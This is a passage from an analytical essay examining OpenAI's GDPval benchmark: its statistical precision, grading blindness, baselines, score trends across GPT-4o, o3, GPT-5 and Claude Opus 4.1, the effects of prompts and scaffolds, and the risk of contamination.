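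Hiring more graders would hardly reduce this error, which would fall only to about 2.1 points even with unlimited verdicts on each task. Grading all 1,320 tasks would cut it to less than 1 point. When two models are compared, part of the error cancels because both do the same tasks. Chance could still easily produce a gap of three points between them, but not one of 25.

Results for single occupations are much less precise. Each model has 45 comparisons per occupation, but they cover only five tasks. The upper bound on the standard error is 22 points, and the more realistic calculation gives about 15. With errors that large, a model equally good at all 44 occupations could be expected to score under 10 percent in its worst occupation and around 70 percent in its best, purely by chance.

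Patwardhan and colleagues report that some occupations have low win rates for every model. The seven models' results are not independent, because experts compared all of them with the same five human deliverables in each occupation. If those deliverables happened to be excellent, every model would have a low win rate, whatever its ability in the occupation as a whole.

### How blind the comparisons are

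OpenAI removed the models' names from the filenames but didn't change the style or content of the deliverables. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have been able to guess the source of some deliverables. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

Graders also knew the purpose of the project, so they had reason to look for signs of AI. A grader who resents AI could mark down work that seems machine-made, and one who is enthusiastic about AI could rate it higher. OpenAI could have estimated how often graders were able to tell which deliverable was machine-made by asking them, after each verdict, which one they thought a person had made, but Patwardhan and colleagues report no such check.

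A constant bias would shift every model's score in the same direction and leave the trend mostly intact. But if graders dislike AI work and newer models' work is harder to recognise, scores will rise even when the quality of the work hasn't improved. This could explain a few points, but it probably couldn't explain a doubling or tripling of the score, since graders spend an hour on each comparison and have to justify their choice.

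### How much formatting counts

Appearance influences the scores more, and some of that influence is legitimate. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) highlights a chart of win rates by file type. Claude Opus 4.1 won 14 percent of comparisons on plain text, but 45 percent on Excel, 46 percent on PDF and 48 percent on PowerPoint files. GPT-5 won 22 percent on plain text and 36 percent on Excel files.

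The Decoder suggests that layout and visual design probably influence graders, so a model can gain from neat formatting even when its content is no better, but loses that advantage with plain text. This is plausible, but the chart doesn't establish it. Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work.

Differences in the quality of the human deliverables could also explain the gap. Professionals who write for a living may produce excellent plain text, while those who only occasionally make slides may produce clumsy ones. A model equally good at both formats would then win more often on slides.

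Patwardhan and colleagues had a model sort the graders' written reasons into categories. It labeled 5.05 percent of GPT-5's samples as having broken formatting and 2.22 percent as having factual errors. The researchers conclude that factual errors are relatively rare, but the low number may partly reflect errors that graders missed. A grader can see at a glance that a table runs off the page, while finding a wrong figure may mean redoing the calculation.

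The seven published categories also don't explain why graders preferred the professional's work in most of GPT-5's losses. Together they cover about 18 percent of its samples, but it lost 61 percent of its comparisons.

Formatting is part of the job when the deliverable is a slide deck for a client, so it should count toward the score. But this makes a higher score harder to interpret, because a company could raise it either by improving the analysis or just by training a model to make more attractive slides.

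### One professional's work as the baseline

For each task, graders compare every model's work with the same deliverable, made by the professional who wrote the task. A win therefore means that a grader preferred the model's work to one person's attempt, not to the best possible work or an average of what several professionals would produce. It doesn't show how good either deliverable is, since both could be poor or both excellent.

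Several features of the procedure make the task writer's own deliverable hard to beat. The writers are unusually accomplished and know exactly what their own requests mean. When the deliverable already existed, the writer could base the request on it, which almost guaranteed that the two would match well. Reviewers also sent tasks back for revision, whereas OpenAI counted all three of a model's attempts, including the bad ones.

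Other features may have made the human deliverables easier to beat. OpenAI occasionally offered contributors bonuses to work faster, subject to quality checks. People may also take less care over a test sample than over work for a client who could dismiss them.

OpenAI could find out how demanding the baseline is by giving the same request to a second professional in the occupation and having graders compare the two human deliverables. If the second professional won only 40 percent of the time, a model with a 40 percent win rate would already be as good as a typical professional. Patwardhan and colleagues report no such comparison, so parity in GDPval means parity with the task writers, and nobody knows how much better or worse they are than a typical professional.

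This uncertainty affects the level of the scores more than the trend. GPT-4o and GPT-5 were compared with the same human work, so a decline in the quality of that work can't explain a large gap between their scores.

### OpenAI's case for win rates

Patwardhan and colleagues chose expert comparisons as their main measure because the deliverables are too complex for a program to mark reliably. Comparisons also let graders weigh qualities, such as style, that are hard to put into an answer key.

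The GDPval paper also argues that a win rate, unlike an exam score, has no upper limit, because OpenAI could replace the human baseline with increasingly strong models and keep testing. The method can be extended this way, but the published score can't rise above 100 percent against the same human deliverables. Once a model becomes the baseline, a score of 60 percent means that a new model beats an old one, and it no longer directly measures performance against professionals.

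A win rate also ignores the size of each win. A memo slightly better than the professional's counts as much as one that is far better, so the score measures only how often experts prefer the model's work.

This affects the shape of a trend in win rates. Suppose the quality gap between the model's deliverable and the professional's follows a bell curve across tasks, with a standard deviation of one unit. A model that is two units worse on average wins 2 percent of comparisons. The win rate rises to 16 percent at one unit worse, 50 percent at equal quality, 84 percent at one unit better and 98 percent at two units better. Each one-unit improvement adds 34 percentage points near the middle but only 14 at the ends. A model that improves at a constant pace will therefore seem to speed up as it approaches the professionals' quality and slow down after passing it.

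## GDPval results in September 2025, from GPT-4o to GPT-5

In GDPval's first round, GPT-4o won or tied about one in eight comparisons with the professionals' work. GPT-5, which OpenAI released fifteen months later, won or tied nearly two in five. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 had the best score, winning or tying just under half.

| Model | Company | Release date | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | OpenAI | 13 May 2024 | 12.5% |
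| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | 25 March 2025 | Between GPT-4o and o3 |
| o4-mini | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 29.1% |
| o3 | OpenAI | 16 April 2025 | 35.2% |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July 2025 | Between GPT-4o and o3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Anthropic | 5 August 2025 | 47.6% |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August 2025 | 39.0% |

The figures for OpenAI's four models come from the analysis of speed and cost by Patwardhan and colleagues. OpenAI's launch chart has slightly different figures. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* gives GPT-4o 12.4 percent, and Clark (2025), in *Import AI 429*, gives o3 34.1 percent and GPT-5 38.8 percent. OpenAI used 38.8 percent again in later tables but doesn't explain the differences, which are tiny except for o3's 1.1 points.

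Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6 percent of its comparisons and lost 52.4 percent, so it was below parity even if ties count as wins. GPT-5 was much further below parity. It trailed Claude by 8.8 points, about twice the gap between GPT-5 and o3, though Axios' *Bots are elbowing out humans in skill at office work* (2025) called it "a close second."

Comparisons between companies also depend on the software around each model. OpenAI ran its own models with web search and a code execution tool. It ran competitors' models through their makers' apps, which handled files better than their APIs did. Claude's app had an upgraded feature for creating files, which may partly explain Claude's lead.

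### Two inconsistencies in OpenAI's account

In the main text of its launch page, OpenAI reported that performance more than doubled from GPT-4o to GPT-5, but in a chart caption it reported that performance more than tripled "in a year". The tripling is correct, since GPT-5's score of 39.0 is 3.1 times GPT-4o's 12.5, but the two models were released nearly 15 months apart. Transformer reported a rise from roughly 10 to 35 percent. Those figures probably count only clear wins, because GPT-5's clear-win rate was 35.5 percent.

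The other inconsistency concerns parity with the professionals. In the launch-day version of their paper, Patwardhan and colleagues gave Claude's score as 47.6 percent, then wrote that models matched or beat the professionals "in just over half the tasks". The first revision kept that wording. The version for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, has "just under half", as OpenAI's launch page did from the start. The original wording was probably a slip, but it wrongly put the best model above parity.

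### How linear the trend is

Patwardhan and colleagues write that the performance of OpenAI's leading models rose "roughly linearly over time", and OpenAI calls this "a clear linear trend" on its page. A simple way to check this is to divide each gain by the time between releases.

| Step | Time between releases | Gain | Gain per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o3 | 338 days (11.1 months) | 22.7 points | 2.0 points |
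| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 days (3.7 months) | 3.8 points | 1.0 point |
| GPT-4o to GPT-5 | 451 days (14.8 months) | 26.5 points | 1.8 points |

OpenAI's GDPval scores rose half as fast after o3 as before it. If the launch chart's figures are used instead, the pace fell by about a third, from 2.0 to 1.3 points a month. GPT-5 would have scored about 43 percent if the earlier pace had continued.

The slowdown looks a little sharper if one converts the scores into differences in quality. In the bell-curve model, where one unit is the standard deviation of the quality gap across tasks, GPT-4o's score implies that its work was on average 1.15 units worse than the professionals'. The gap was 0.38 units for o3 and 0.28 for GPT-5. It therefore shrank by 0.07 units a month from GPT-4o to o3 and by 0.03 a month from o3 to GPT-5.

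But 220 tasks are too few to measure how fast OpenAI's models improved from o3 to GPT-5. The standard error of the difference between two models is about 2.5 points, so the 95 percent interval for this gain runs from about −1 to 9 points. That range includes both no progress since April and slightly faster progress than before. The gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5 is much clearer, at about ten times its standard error.

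"Roughly linear" is a fair description of the scores, since a straight line passes within two points of all three leading models. But that isn't much of a finding, because the line has only three data points, all from one company, and two of them are less than four months apart. OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, between GPT-4o and o3 but didn't include it in GDPval's first round. Without it, the plot can't show whether the score climbed steadily over the eleven months between GPT-4o and o3 or jumped when reasoning models arrived.

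OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on the same day, but their scores differ by six points, more than the gain from o3 to GPT-5. Using o4-mini instead of o3 in the trend would turn the slowdown into an acceleration, with scores rising by 1.5 points a month at first and then by 2.7. Nobody would pick o4-mini as OpenAI's best model of April 2025, but with only three models in the trend, chance error in any one score could change its shape.

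OpenAI's own models show no acceleration in GDPval scores, although Axios reported on launch day that the gains "are accelerating". The trend accelerates only if its last step goes from OpenAI's o3 to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, a gain of 3.4 points a month. Towards AI's *TAI #172* also compares models across companies, and finds a fourfold rise "in just one year" from GPT-4o to Claude.

One can reasonably track the best model available from any company, because an employer could buy it. But OpenAI tested no Claude model earlier than Claude Opus 4.1, which was an upgrade to an existing model. That existing model might have scored nearly as well, in which case much of the apparent jump happened earlier. Models from different companies also don't follow one common trend. Grok 4 scored lower than o3, though xAI released it almost three months later.

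### What the trend means for the stall debate

GDPval is strong evidence that models improved over the fifteen months from GPT-4o to GPT-5, and not only at exams. Experienced professionals compared both models' work with the same human deliverables for the same requests, and judged GPT-5's work at least as good as the human's three times as often as GPT-4o's. Marcus had not heard many companies say that 2025 models were much more useful to them than 2024 models. GDPval doesn't measure how much companies gained from using the models, but the 2025 models it tested did far better than the 2024 model on work that companies pay for.

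The results also count against Newport's view that post-training brought no large leaps in practical ability. The step from GPT-4o to o3 spans the shift to post-training, and o3 differed in being trained to think for longer before responding. If writing a better legal memo or care plan counts as practical ability, then it improved greatly during the period Newport describes. He could reply that GDPval is itself a benchmark with unusually tidy requests. That could partly explain why the scores are high, but it's harder to see why tidy requests would triple them.

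GDPval helps explain why GPT-5 disappointed some people. Between 82 and 86 percent of the gain from GPT-4o to GPT-5, depending on the figures used, had already arrived with o3 in April 2025. Someone who switched from o3 to GPT-5 could expect only four or five more wins or ties per hundred similar tasks, while someone who switched from GPT-4o could expect about 26 more if they ran GPT-5 at the high reasoning effort used for its score.

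GDPval's scores support both the claim that AI improved a great deal in a little over a year and the claim that GPT-5 was a small step. A commentator who inferred a plateau from GPT-5's launch was extrapolating from less than four months of progress, and the scores for those months fit a plateau about as well as they fit no slowdown.

### Which tasks models did better on

Models' win rates were highest on tasks that take a professional up to two hours and declined steadily as tasks got longer. OpenAI estimates that about a quarter of the gold tasks take less than two and a half hours, so the best results cover a minority of the test. The pattern fits METR's finding that models fail more often on longer programming tasks. Length may not be the cause, because long tasks may also come from different occupations or require more files.

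The strongest models came close to parity in government, retail and wholesale trade, while every model had a low win rate in some other sectors. Claude had the best score in eight of the nine sectors, according to TechRadar. But each sector has only 20 to 25 gold tasks, so its score has a standard error of roughly 7 to 11 points, and a different set of tasks could easily reorder the sectors.

Transformer reports that graders usually preferred GPT-5's and Claude's work to the professionals' in software development, and suggests that AI developers have concentrated on automating their own jobs. This is plausible, and AI companies have given programming more attention than fields like property management, but the result comes from only five tasks.

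Transformer also suggests that models did less well in occupations where people build connections over time or work out what a client really wants. GDPval can't test that explanation directly because it leaves out tasks that involve communication between people. A low score in such an occupation has to come from the documents, spreadsheets and slides that the occupation's five tasks required.

Claude led on every file type except plain text, where GPT-5 was ahead. At launch, Patwardhan and colleagues called plain text "more of a measure of pure textual intelligence", which suggested that GPT-5 was the more intelligent model and Claude was better at presentation. They were right to remove the remark later, because differences in the tasks or the human deliverables could also explain the pattern.

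### Why models lost

The seven categories into which Patwardhan and colleagues sorted the graders' reasons fall under three headings. Adding up the categories under each heading gives these shares of all of a model's comparisons, including those it won:

| Reason | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed to follow instructions | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
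| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |
| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |

Failing to follow instructions means leaving out a deliverable, a required section or a visual, or supplying the wrong file format. Gemini and Grok often left out a promised file or ignored the data in the reference files. Some of these failures may be due to the apps through which OpenAI ran the models. A model that can write a good budget but can't attach a spreadsheet fails the task, as it should from a client's point of view, but its developer might fix the problem without improving the model.

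The original account of GPT-5's losses doesn't fit this table. Patwardhan and colleagues first wrote that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors and had the fewest problems with instructions. In the table, which they published later, GPT-5 has more instruction failures than formatting failures, and slightly more instruction failures than Claude. But GPT-5 also lost more comparisons than Claude, and instruction failures account for about 16 percent of each model's losses. The conference version describes both models as better than Gemini and Grok at following instructions, which the table supports. However, their 2026 poster again says that GPT-5's losses were concentrated in formatting.

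The labels cover only about 30 percent of GPT-5's losses, partly because the researchers left them blank when a grader's reason was unclear. Each loss could have only one label, so a deck with ugly slides and a missing section was labeled for just one of those faults. That may be why only 5 percent of GPT-5's comparisons are labeled "broken formatting", although more than half of its PDFs contained black squares and 86 percent of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors.

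Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI at work, drew an optimistic conclusion from the failure analysis. In One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work*, he noted that models lost mainly because of poor formatting and failures to follow instructions exactly, rather than invented facts, and called formatting and instruction-following "areas of rapid improvement". A formatting error such as a black square in a PDF is indeed easier to fix than a wrong diagnosis. But the labelled failures are a weak basis for expecting rapid gains, because about 70 percent of GPT-5's losses have no label. In many of those, the grader may have just thought the professional did a better job.

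### How serious GPT-5's losses were

A loss can mean that the model's memo was slightly less helpful than the professional's, or that using it would have led to a lawsuit. To distinguish these cases, the experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses also rated how serious each one was.

About 3 percent of the ratings were "catastrophic", meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. The definition's examples are insulting a customer, giving the wrong diagnosis, recommending fraud and suggesting something that would cause physical harm. About 26 percent were "bad", meaning unfit for use but not dangerous. About 48 percent were "acceptable but subpar", meaning a client could have used the work but the professional's was stronger. In the other 23 percent, the new expert disagreed with the original verdict and thought GPT-5's work was better.

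These percentages apply only to losses. Combining them with GPT-5's overall score gives a rough picture of 100 comparisons:

| Outcome | Out of 100 |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 won or tied | 39 |
| GPT-5 lost, but another expert preferred its work | 14 |
| GPT-5 lost with acceptable work | 29 |
| GPT-5 lost with bad work | 16 |
| GPT-5 lost with catastrophic work | 2 |

By this estimate, about four fifths of GPT-5's deliverables were usable, a much better result than its score of 39 percent suggests. The estimate may be slightly too high, because nobody rated the winning deliverables, and some of them may have been poor but still better than the human work.

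The catastrophic failures matter more than one would expect from their number. A rate of about one in 55 would be tolerable for drafts that a lawyer checks anyway, but disastrous for advice that goes straight to patients. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their savings estimates leave out the cost of such mistakes.

OpenAI didn't publish severity ratings for the professionals' losing deliverables, so the ratings don't show whether people in these jobs make catastrophic mistakes less often than GPT-5 did. It also published none for GPT-4o, so although models won more often over time, it is unclear whether their worst work became less dangerous.

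### How commentators used the results

People who thought AI progress was continuing adopted GDPval quickly. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called it "a very good benchmark" in his newsletter and thought it might do for the wider economy what SWE-bench had done for coding. He argued that AI companies were now testing their systems on 44 kinds of job, and that the systems were already "extremely close" to fitting into those jobs as people do. "Soon, they'll be better than many humans at these tasks," he wrote, and expected extremely strange things to happen to the economy as a result.

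Clark's prediction about tasks was reasonable, but his description of the present was less so. GPT-5 lost 61 percent of its comparisons, and a system that can write a concierge's procedure manual from complete notes isn't close to replacing the concierge.

Mollick wrote that the human experts "won, but barely", and that the next generation of models should beat them on average if current patterns held. The margin was narrow against Claude but not against the other six models. He also insisted that GDPval measured tasks, not jobs. His own job includes teaching, research, administration and supporting students, and a model that took over one of those would change his work without replacing him.

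The newsletter Smol AI overstated the result with a headline that put Claude Opus 4.1 "within 95% of AGI". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means a system that can do most of what people can do. The 95 percent presumably comes from dividing 47.6 by 50. Even a score of 50 percent would only mean that a model matched the task writers on self-contained computer work. It would not measure performance on the rest of those jobs, let alone general intelligence.

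Julian Schrittwieser, an Anthropic researcher who had helped create the game-playing systems AlphaGo and MuZero at DeepMind, made the fullest use of GDPval against the claim that AI progress had stalled. PPC Land's *AI researcher challenges claims of development slowdown with exponential data* dates his post, *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again*, to 27 September 2025, two days after GDPval's launch. Schrittwieser compared talk of an AI bubble to early 2020, when politicians and journalists kept treating a Covid pandemic as a remote possibility long after the trend in cases had made it obvious. In his view, people saw AI still making mistakes on tasks and wrongly concluded that it would never do them well.

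He cited METR's results, which showed the length of programming tasks that models could complete growing exponentially. Since those tasks cover only software, he turned to GDPval to see whether other industries showed similar progress. He anticipated the objection that OpenAI's results seemed to level off at GPT-5, attributed this to GPT-5 being a consumer product, and pointed out that Claude Opus 4.1 was above the earlier trend.

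That is a fair reply to anyone who treats GPT-5's score as the limit of what was possible in August 2025. But it has the same weakness as every trend drawn across companies, because there was no earlier Claude score to compare against. His explanation for GPT-5 is also a guess, and the sampling error is large enough that no explanation is needed.

In a passage that Clark quoted with approval, Schrittwieser wrote that there had been consistent exponential improvement "over many years and across many industries", so a sudden stop would be extremely surprising. The "many years" come from METR's results, which mostly cover one industry, and the "many industries" from GDPval's, which cover only fifteen months. GDPval's trend also isn't exponential. Its score tripled from 12.5 to 39.0 percent but can't triple again, because it can't exceed 100 percent. GDPval still supports his argument as evidence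 that progress extended beyond software.

### Schrittwieser's forecasts

Schrittwieser extended the trends into three forecasts:

- By the middle of 2026, models would be able to work on their own for a full eight-hour day.
- Before the end of 2026, at least one model would match human experts across many industries.
- By the end of 2027, models would frequently outperform experts on many tasks.

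The forecast about a full working day relies on METR's results. METR's estimate for GPT-5 was two hours and seventeen minutes, so reaching eight hours would take 1.8 doublings. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) gives METR's doubling time as about seven months, or perhaps as little as three if only models after 2024 are counted. A model would reach eight hours in late August 2026 at the slower rate and in January 2026 at the faster one. Schrittwieser's date falls between the two, closer to August. But METR's measure requires success only half the time, and an employee who completed only half of a day's assignments wouldn't normally be considered able to work alone.

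GDPval's results help assess Schrittwieser's forecast about AI matching experts. GPT-5 needed about 11 more points to reach 50 percent. At the average pace since GPT-4o, an OpenAI model would get there around February 2026, and at the slower pace since o3, around the beginning of July. Claude needed only 2.4 points, plus a little more to account for ties. Schrittwieser called his extrapolation relatively conservative, and this forecast was, because even if the pace had halved again, parity could still have come soon after his deadline. In their 2026 poster, Patwardhan and colleagues reported a top score of roughly 74 percent.

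The forecast for 2027 is too vague to be very useful. In September 2025, graders already preferred GPT-5's deliverable in more than a third of comparisons, which some people would call "frequently". A forecast about GDPval scores or jobs would have been easier to prove wrong.

### The sceptics' better argument

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (February 2026) praises GDPval for its realistic tasks and the work of hundreds of experts, but calls it a good example of the "fundamentally flawed" approach of building ever more complex benchmarks to anticipate when AI will be able to do people's jobs. The article compares this approach to the joke about a man who looks for his keys under a streetlight, where the light is good, instead of where he dropped them.

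Epoch AI objected to treating a GDPval score as a measure of how soon jobs will be automated, as Clark came close to doing. It wasn't arguing that progress had stalled, and had itself found large improvements from GPT-4 to GPT-5. A researcher can test a model on a spreadsheet task much more easily than on a month of dealing with an indecisive client, and models may be improving at different rates on the two. The rise from 12.5 to 39.0 percent is still evidence of progress on well-defined assignments. But the objection undermines the inference that models will soon do these jobs because they will soon match experts on GDPval, and the September results offered very little evidence for that inference.

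## What raises a score besides a better model

A GDPval score depends on both the model and its set-up, which includes the prompt, the tools and a setting for how much the model computes. A rise in scores measures improvement in the models only if the set-up stays the same across models. Patwardhan and colleagues ran several experiments that changed the set-up but kept the same model, and some of these changes raised the score by more than switching from o3 to GPT-5 did.

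### Reasoning effort

Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a model computes before it answers. Patwardhan and colleagues ran o3 and GPT-5 at low, medium and high effort. More effort raised o3's score by up to 4.3 points and GPT-5's by up to 6.1, presumably measured from low effort to high.

GPT-5 scored 39.0 percent at high effort. Subtracting 6.1 points gives about 33 percent at low effort, below o3's published 35.2 percent, so OpenAI could have reported a decline from o3 to GPT-5 by running GPT-5 at low effort. Differences in effort may also explain part of the disappointment with GPT-5 in August 2025. The system that decided which version of GPT-5 answered a question malfunctioned at launch, so some users probably got quicker and weaker answers than the ones GDPval's graders saw.

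OpenAI's newer models also used more computation per task. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a professional's work on a gold task costs $361 on average, and they report how many times cheaper each model was. Those ratios imply an average cost of about 7 cents for GPT-4o, 75 cents for o3 and 76 cents for GPT-5. o3 and GPT-5 can therefore be compared fairly on cost, but GPT-5 cost about eleven times as much per task as GPT-4o.

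The gain since GPT-4o still matters. GPT-4o isn't a reasoning model, and much of what OpenAI added with o1 and o3 is the ability to use extra computation to write a better memo. An employer who would otherwise pay $361 also has little reason to care about 69 cents. But the trend doesn't show how much better models became at a constant price.

### A prompt that makes the model check its files

Many of GPT-5's failures were obvious formatting errors, so Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a long prompt to prevent them. It tells the model to:

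1. convert every page or slide into an image;
2. look at the images for text that is cut off, overlapping or hard to read;
3. run a program that checks for faults such as blank pages;
4. compare the deliverable with each instruction in the request;
5. open the final files to make sure they work.

If any check fails, the model must fix the problem and start again. The prompt also bans a nonstandard hyphen that some computers display badly and requires the model to make PDFs with LibreOffice, a free office program.

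With the new prompt, GPT-5 inspected its deliverables as images 97 percent of the time, up from 15 percent. The black squares previously found in more than half of its PDFs disappeared. The share of its PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86 to 64 percent, and its win rate against the professionals rose by 5 percentage points.

The gains from prompting were limited. Nearly two thirds of the PowerPoint files still had egregious errors even though GPT-5 was now looking at almost everything it made, so it must often have missed the errors or been unable to fix them. A big improvement in appearance raised the score by only 5 points, so most of GPT-5's losses probably had causes other than appearance.

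Patwardhan and colleagues say the prompt applies to this kind of work in general and isn't overfit to any one question. That's mostly fair, because any client would want these checks. But they wrote it in response to GPT-5's failures on GDPval, and one instruction is not to link to output files because the viewing interface doesn't support links, so a few of the gains may be specific to the test.

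### More attempts and access to the web

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, files, instructions and repeated attempts. Patwardhan and colleagues changed GPT-5's scaffold so that programs the model wrote could fetch pages and files from the internet, and so that the model did each task four times. Another copy of GPT-5 then read the request, the reference files and all four attempts, and picked one to submit.

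This method, called best-of-N sampling, could in principle raise a score a lot. If GPT-5 had an independent 39 percent chance of winning on each attempt, and the judge always recognised a winner, choosing from four attempts would win 86 percent of the time (1 − 0.61⁴). The real gain must have been far smaller, because a model that misunderstands a request will often misunderstand it on all four attempts, and a judge with the same weaknesses may miss the error.

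Patwardhan and colleagues attribute the 5-point gain to prompting, but their chart combines prompting with scaffolding, and they give no separate figure for the scaffold. Some of the gain may therefore come from the extra attempts.

### How much of the trend this could explain

| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| o3, more reasoning effort | up to 4.3 |
| GPT-5, more reasoning effort | up to 6.1 |
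| GPT-5, new prompt | about 5 |
| o3 replaced by GPT-5 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o replaced by GPT-5 | 26.5 |

GPT-5's gain over o3 is smaller than any of the set-up effects. If OpenAI had used the new prompt for GPT-5 but not for o3, the gain would have looked more than twice as large. The set-up effects are also uncertain, because a difference between two scores on 220 tasks has a standard error of about 2.5 points. The prompt's real effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to 10 points.

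The 26.5-point rise from GPT-4o is much harder to explain without a better model. High effort and the new prompt would add about 11 points if their effects add up, which is less than half of the rise. OpenAI also gave its own models the same web search and code tools in the main test, so the trend didn't come from a better scaffold for GPT-5. Comparisons with later models need more care because some of them, including GPT-5.2, were released alongside new tools.

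### Unequal conditions between companies

Test conditions varied much more between companies. OpenAI ran its competitors' models through those companies' own apps, though the first version of the GDPval paper mentions this only for Claude.

OpenAI ran its models in an environment it had prepared for GDPval. The environment contained over a hundred software packages, and OpenAI added several more, including CadQuery for designing 3D parts and Pedalboard for audio effects. The prompt listed these extra packages. An engineer's or sound technician's task is easier with the right software already installed, and the competitors' apps may have lacked it.

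File-handling problems probably lowered Grok's score more than any other model's. Patwardhan and colleagues observed that Grok rejected MP3 files and handled ZIP archives unreliably, and they list plain text as its only output. That would explain many of the cases in which a promised file was missing from Grok's response. The list isn't entirely reliable, though, because it also gives plain text as the only output for GPT-5, which made many PDFs and slides.

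Claude may have benefited from its app, which OpenAI chose for its file-creation feature. That choice was reasonable if the aim was to find each company's best result, but it means Claude's 8.6-point lead over GPT-5 reflects both the model and the app. The new prompt alone would have raised GPT-5 to about 44 percent and roughly halved the gap, although Claude might also have gained from a similar prompt.

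The company, the model and the scaffold all differ between o3 and Claude Opus 4.1. A trend from one to the other can show that the best available product improved, but not how much of the improvement came from the model.

### Training on similar work

A developer can also train a model for the kind of task in the test. OpenAI did this with an internal, experimental version of GPT-5 to see whether more training would raise its GDPval score. It did, but OpenAI hasn't published by how much or what data it used. The experimental version isn't among the seven models in the first round.

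Later academic work gives a better idea of what such training does. In *Agent-R²*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 4,000 office tasks from O*NET occupations, web text and real files found online, and Claude Opus 4.5 demonstrated each one. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a very small open model, to imitate 3,000 of these demonstrations. The model then practised on the other 1,000 tasks, and an AI judge rewarded deliverables that met a rubric, a written list of criteria.

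The small model's GDPval score rose from 32.4 to 51.0 percent, ahead of a related model almost sixty times its size. An AI judge marked the work against GDPval's rubrics, so these scores aren't comparable with rates of wins or ties against professionals. The 18.6-point gain is still large. In a separate test of imitation alone, 1,000 demonstrations added 10.9 points, and quadrupling the number added only 2.2 more.

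Much of what the model learned was to check its work and fix its errors. Before training, it almost never reopened a finished file, and when it met an error while building a deliverable, it wrote the file without fixing the error 55 percent of the time. After training, it rechecked 96 percent of its deliverables and left errors unfixed only 11 percent of the time. OpenAI had to ask GPT-5 for this kind of checking in its prompt.

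The habit also helped on OfficeQA, a test of finding answers in office documents, where the score rose from 2.2 to 14.8 percent. That score is still poor, but the gain suggests that the model had learned more than how to get high marks from a GDPval judge.

*Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026), a larger study by researchers at Tencent and Fudan University, used 16,700 synthetic work tasks and found a smaller gain for a model that had already been through post-training. On GDPval's rubrics, that model went from 79.4 to 82.4, while a model fresh from pretraining went from 45.5 to 73.6. The post-trained model's result is more relevant to released models. It improved most in visual and layout quality, where the share of criteria met rose by 13 points, compared with 6 points for content coverage.

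Some of the learning also depended on the scaffold. The researchers trained one model on work done in Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold and another on work done in the OpenClaw scaffold. On two other tests, each model did better than the other in the scaffold it had trained with. A developer who trains and tests in the same scaffold may therefore get a higher score than a customer who uses a different one.

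### Whether models have seen the tasks

Contamination means that a model's training data include the test. *Soft Contamination* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) explains that this makes the score a biased estimate of how well the model handles tasks it hasn't seen.

The public tasks can't have contaminated the first round, because OpenAI published the gold subset on 25 September 2025, after all seven models had been released. OpenAI had the tasks earlier and hasn't said whether they influenced GPT-5's development. But Claude scored highest, and its developer had no known early access to the tasks, so early access wasn't necessary to do well.

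The risk is greater for later models. The documentation for EvalScope, a program for running benchmarks, describes the rubrics and the professionals' deliverables as public too. A model that had memorised a professional's deliverable could submit a near copy and earn a tie. It could also learn from the rubrics which details earn points, such as the exact name of a worksheet in one auditing task.

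Some researchers already train on the public gold tasks. *ARCANE* (2025) used 175 of them to train a system that writes rubrics for other AI agents, and kept 44 for evaluation. This is legitimate research and doesn't involve the models in GDPval's published results. Nobody appears to have published evidence that a company trained a released frontier model on the gold tasks.

The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because companies rarely disclose their training data and outsiders seem to have done little checking. Pan and colleagues checked their own training data and found no files in common with GDPval, and the closest documents were very different. The requests, however, were similar in kind. A GDPval request was almost as similar to its nearest training request (0.43) as to its nearest neighbour within GDPval (0.46), on a scale where a paraphrase scores 0.93. So the small model's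 gains came from practice on similar work, not from copied answers.

Contamination, which occurs when a model is trained on a benchmark's problems, can raise scores on public tests such as SWE-bench Verified, which is made of real software bugs. *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports that every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks. Models trained on a problem were also more likely to solve it. OpenAI concluded that higher scores no longer reflected meaningful improvements in real software development. The rise in SWE-bench scores from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5 is therefore weaker evidence against the claim that progress has stalled, although contamination is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise.

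OpenAI could check GDPval for the same problem fairly easily. It has 1,100 unpublished tasks, and a model that had memorised the gold subset should do noticeably worse on them. Expert grading would be expensive, but a few hundred of those tasks would be enough to detect a large gap.

### Why a better set-up can still be progress

A client who receives a PDF without black squares is better off, whether the improvement came from training, a prompt or a new tool. Patwardhan and colleagues regard the easy gains from prompting as a sign of what developers can build into their products. Once developers do so, users benefit without having to know that the prompt exists. On this view, measuring progress with a fixed set-up leaves out some of the improvement that people experience.

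Score gains that don't come from a better model are still good evidence against the claim that AI's improvement had no use at work, because an employer buys the whole product. The best score from any company's app is therefore the right number to follow, if employees use a similar set-up. Someone who runs GPT-5 at low reasoning effort with a one-line prompt shouldn't expect the results that graders saw.

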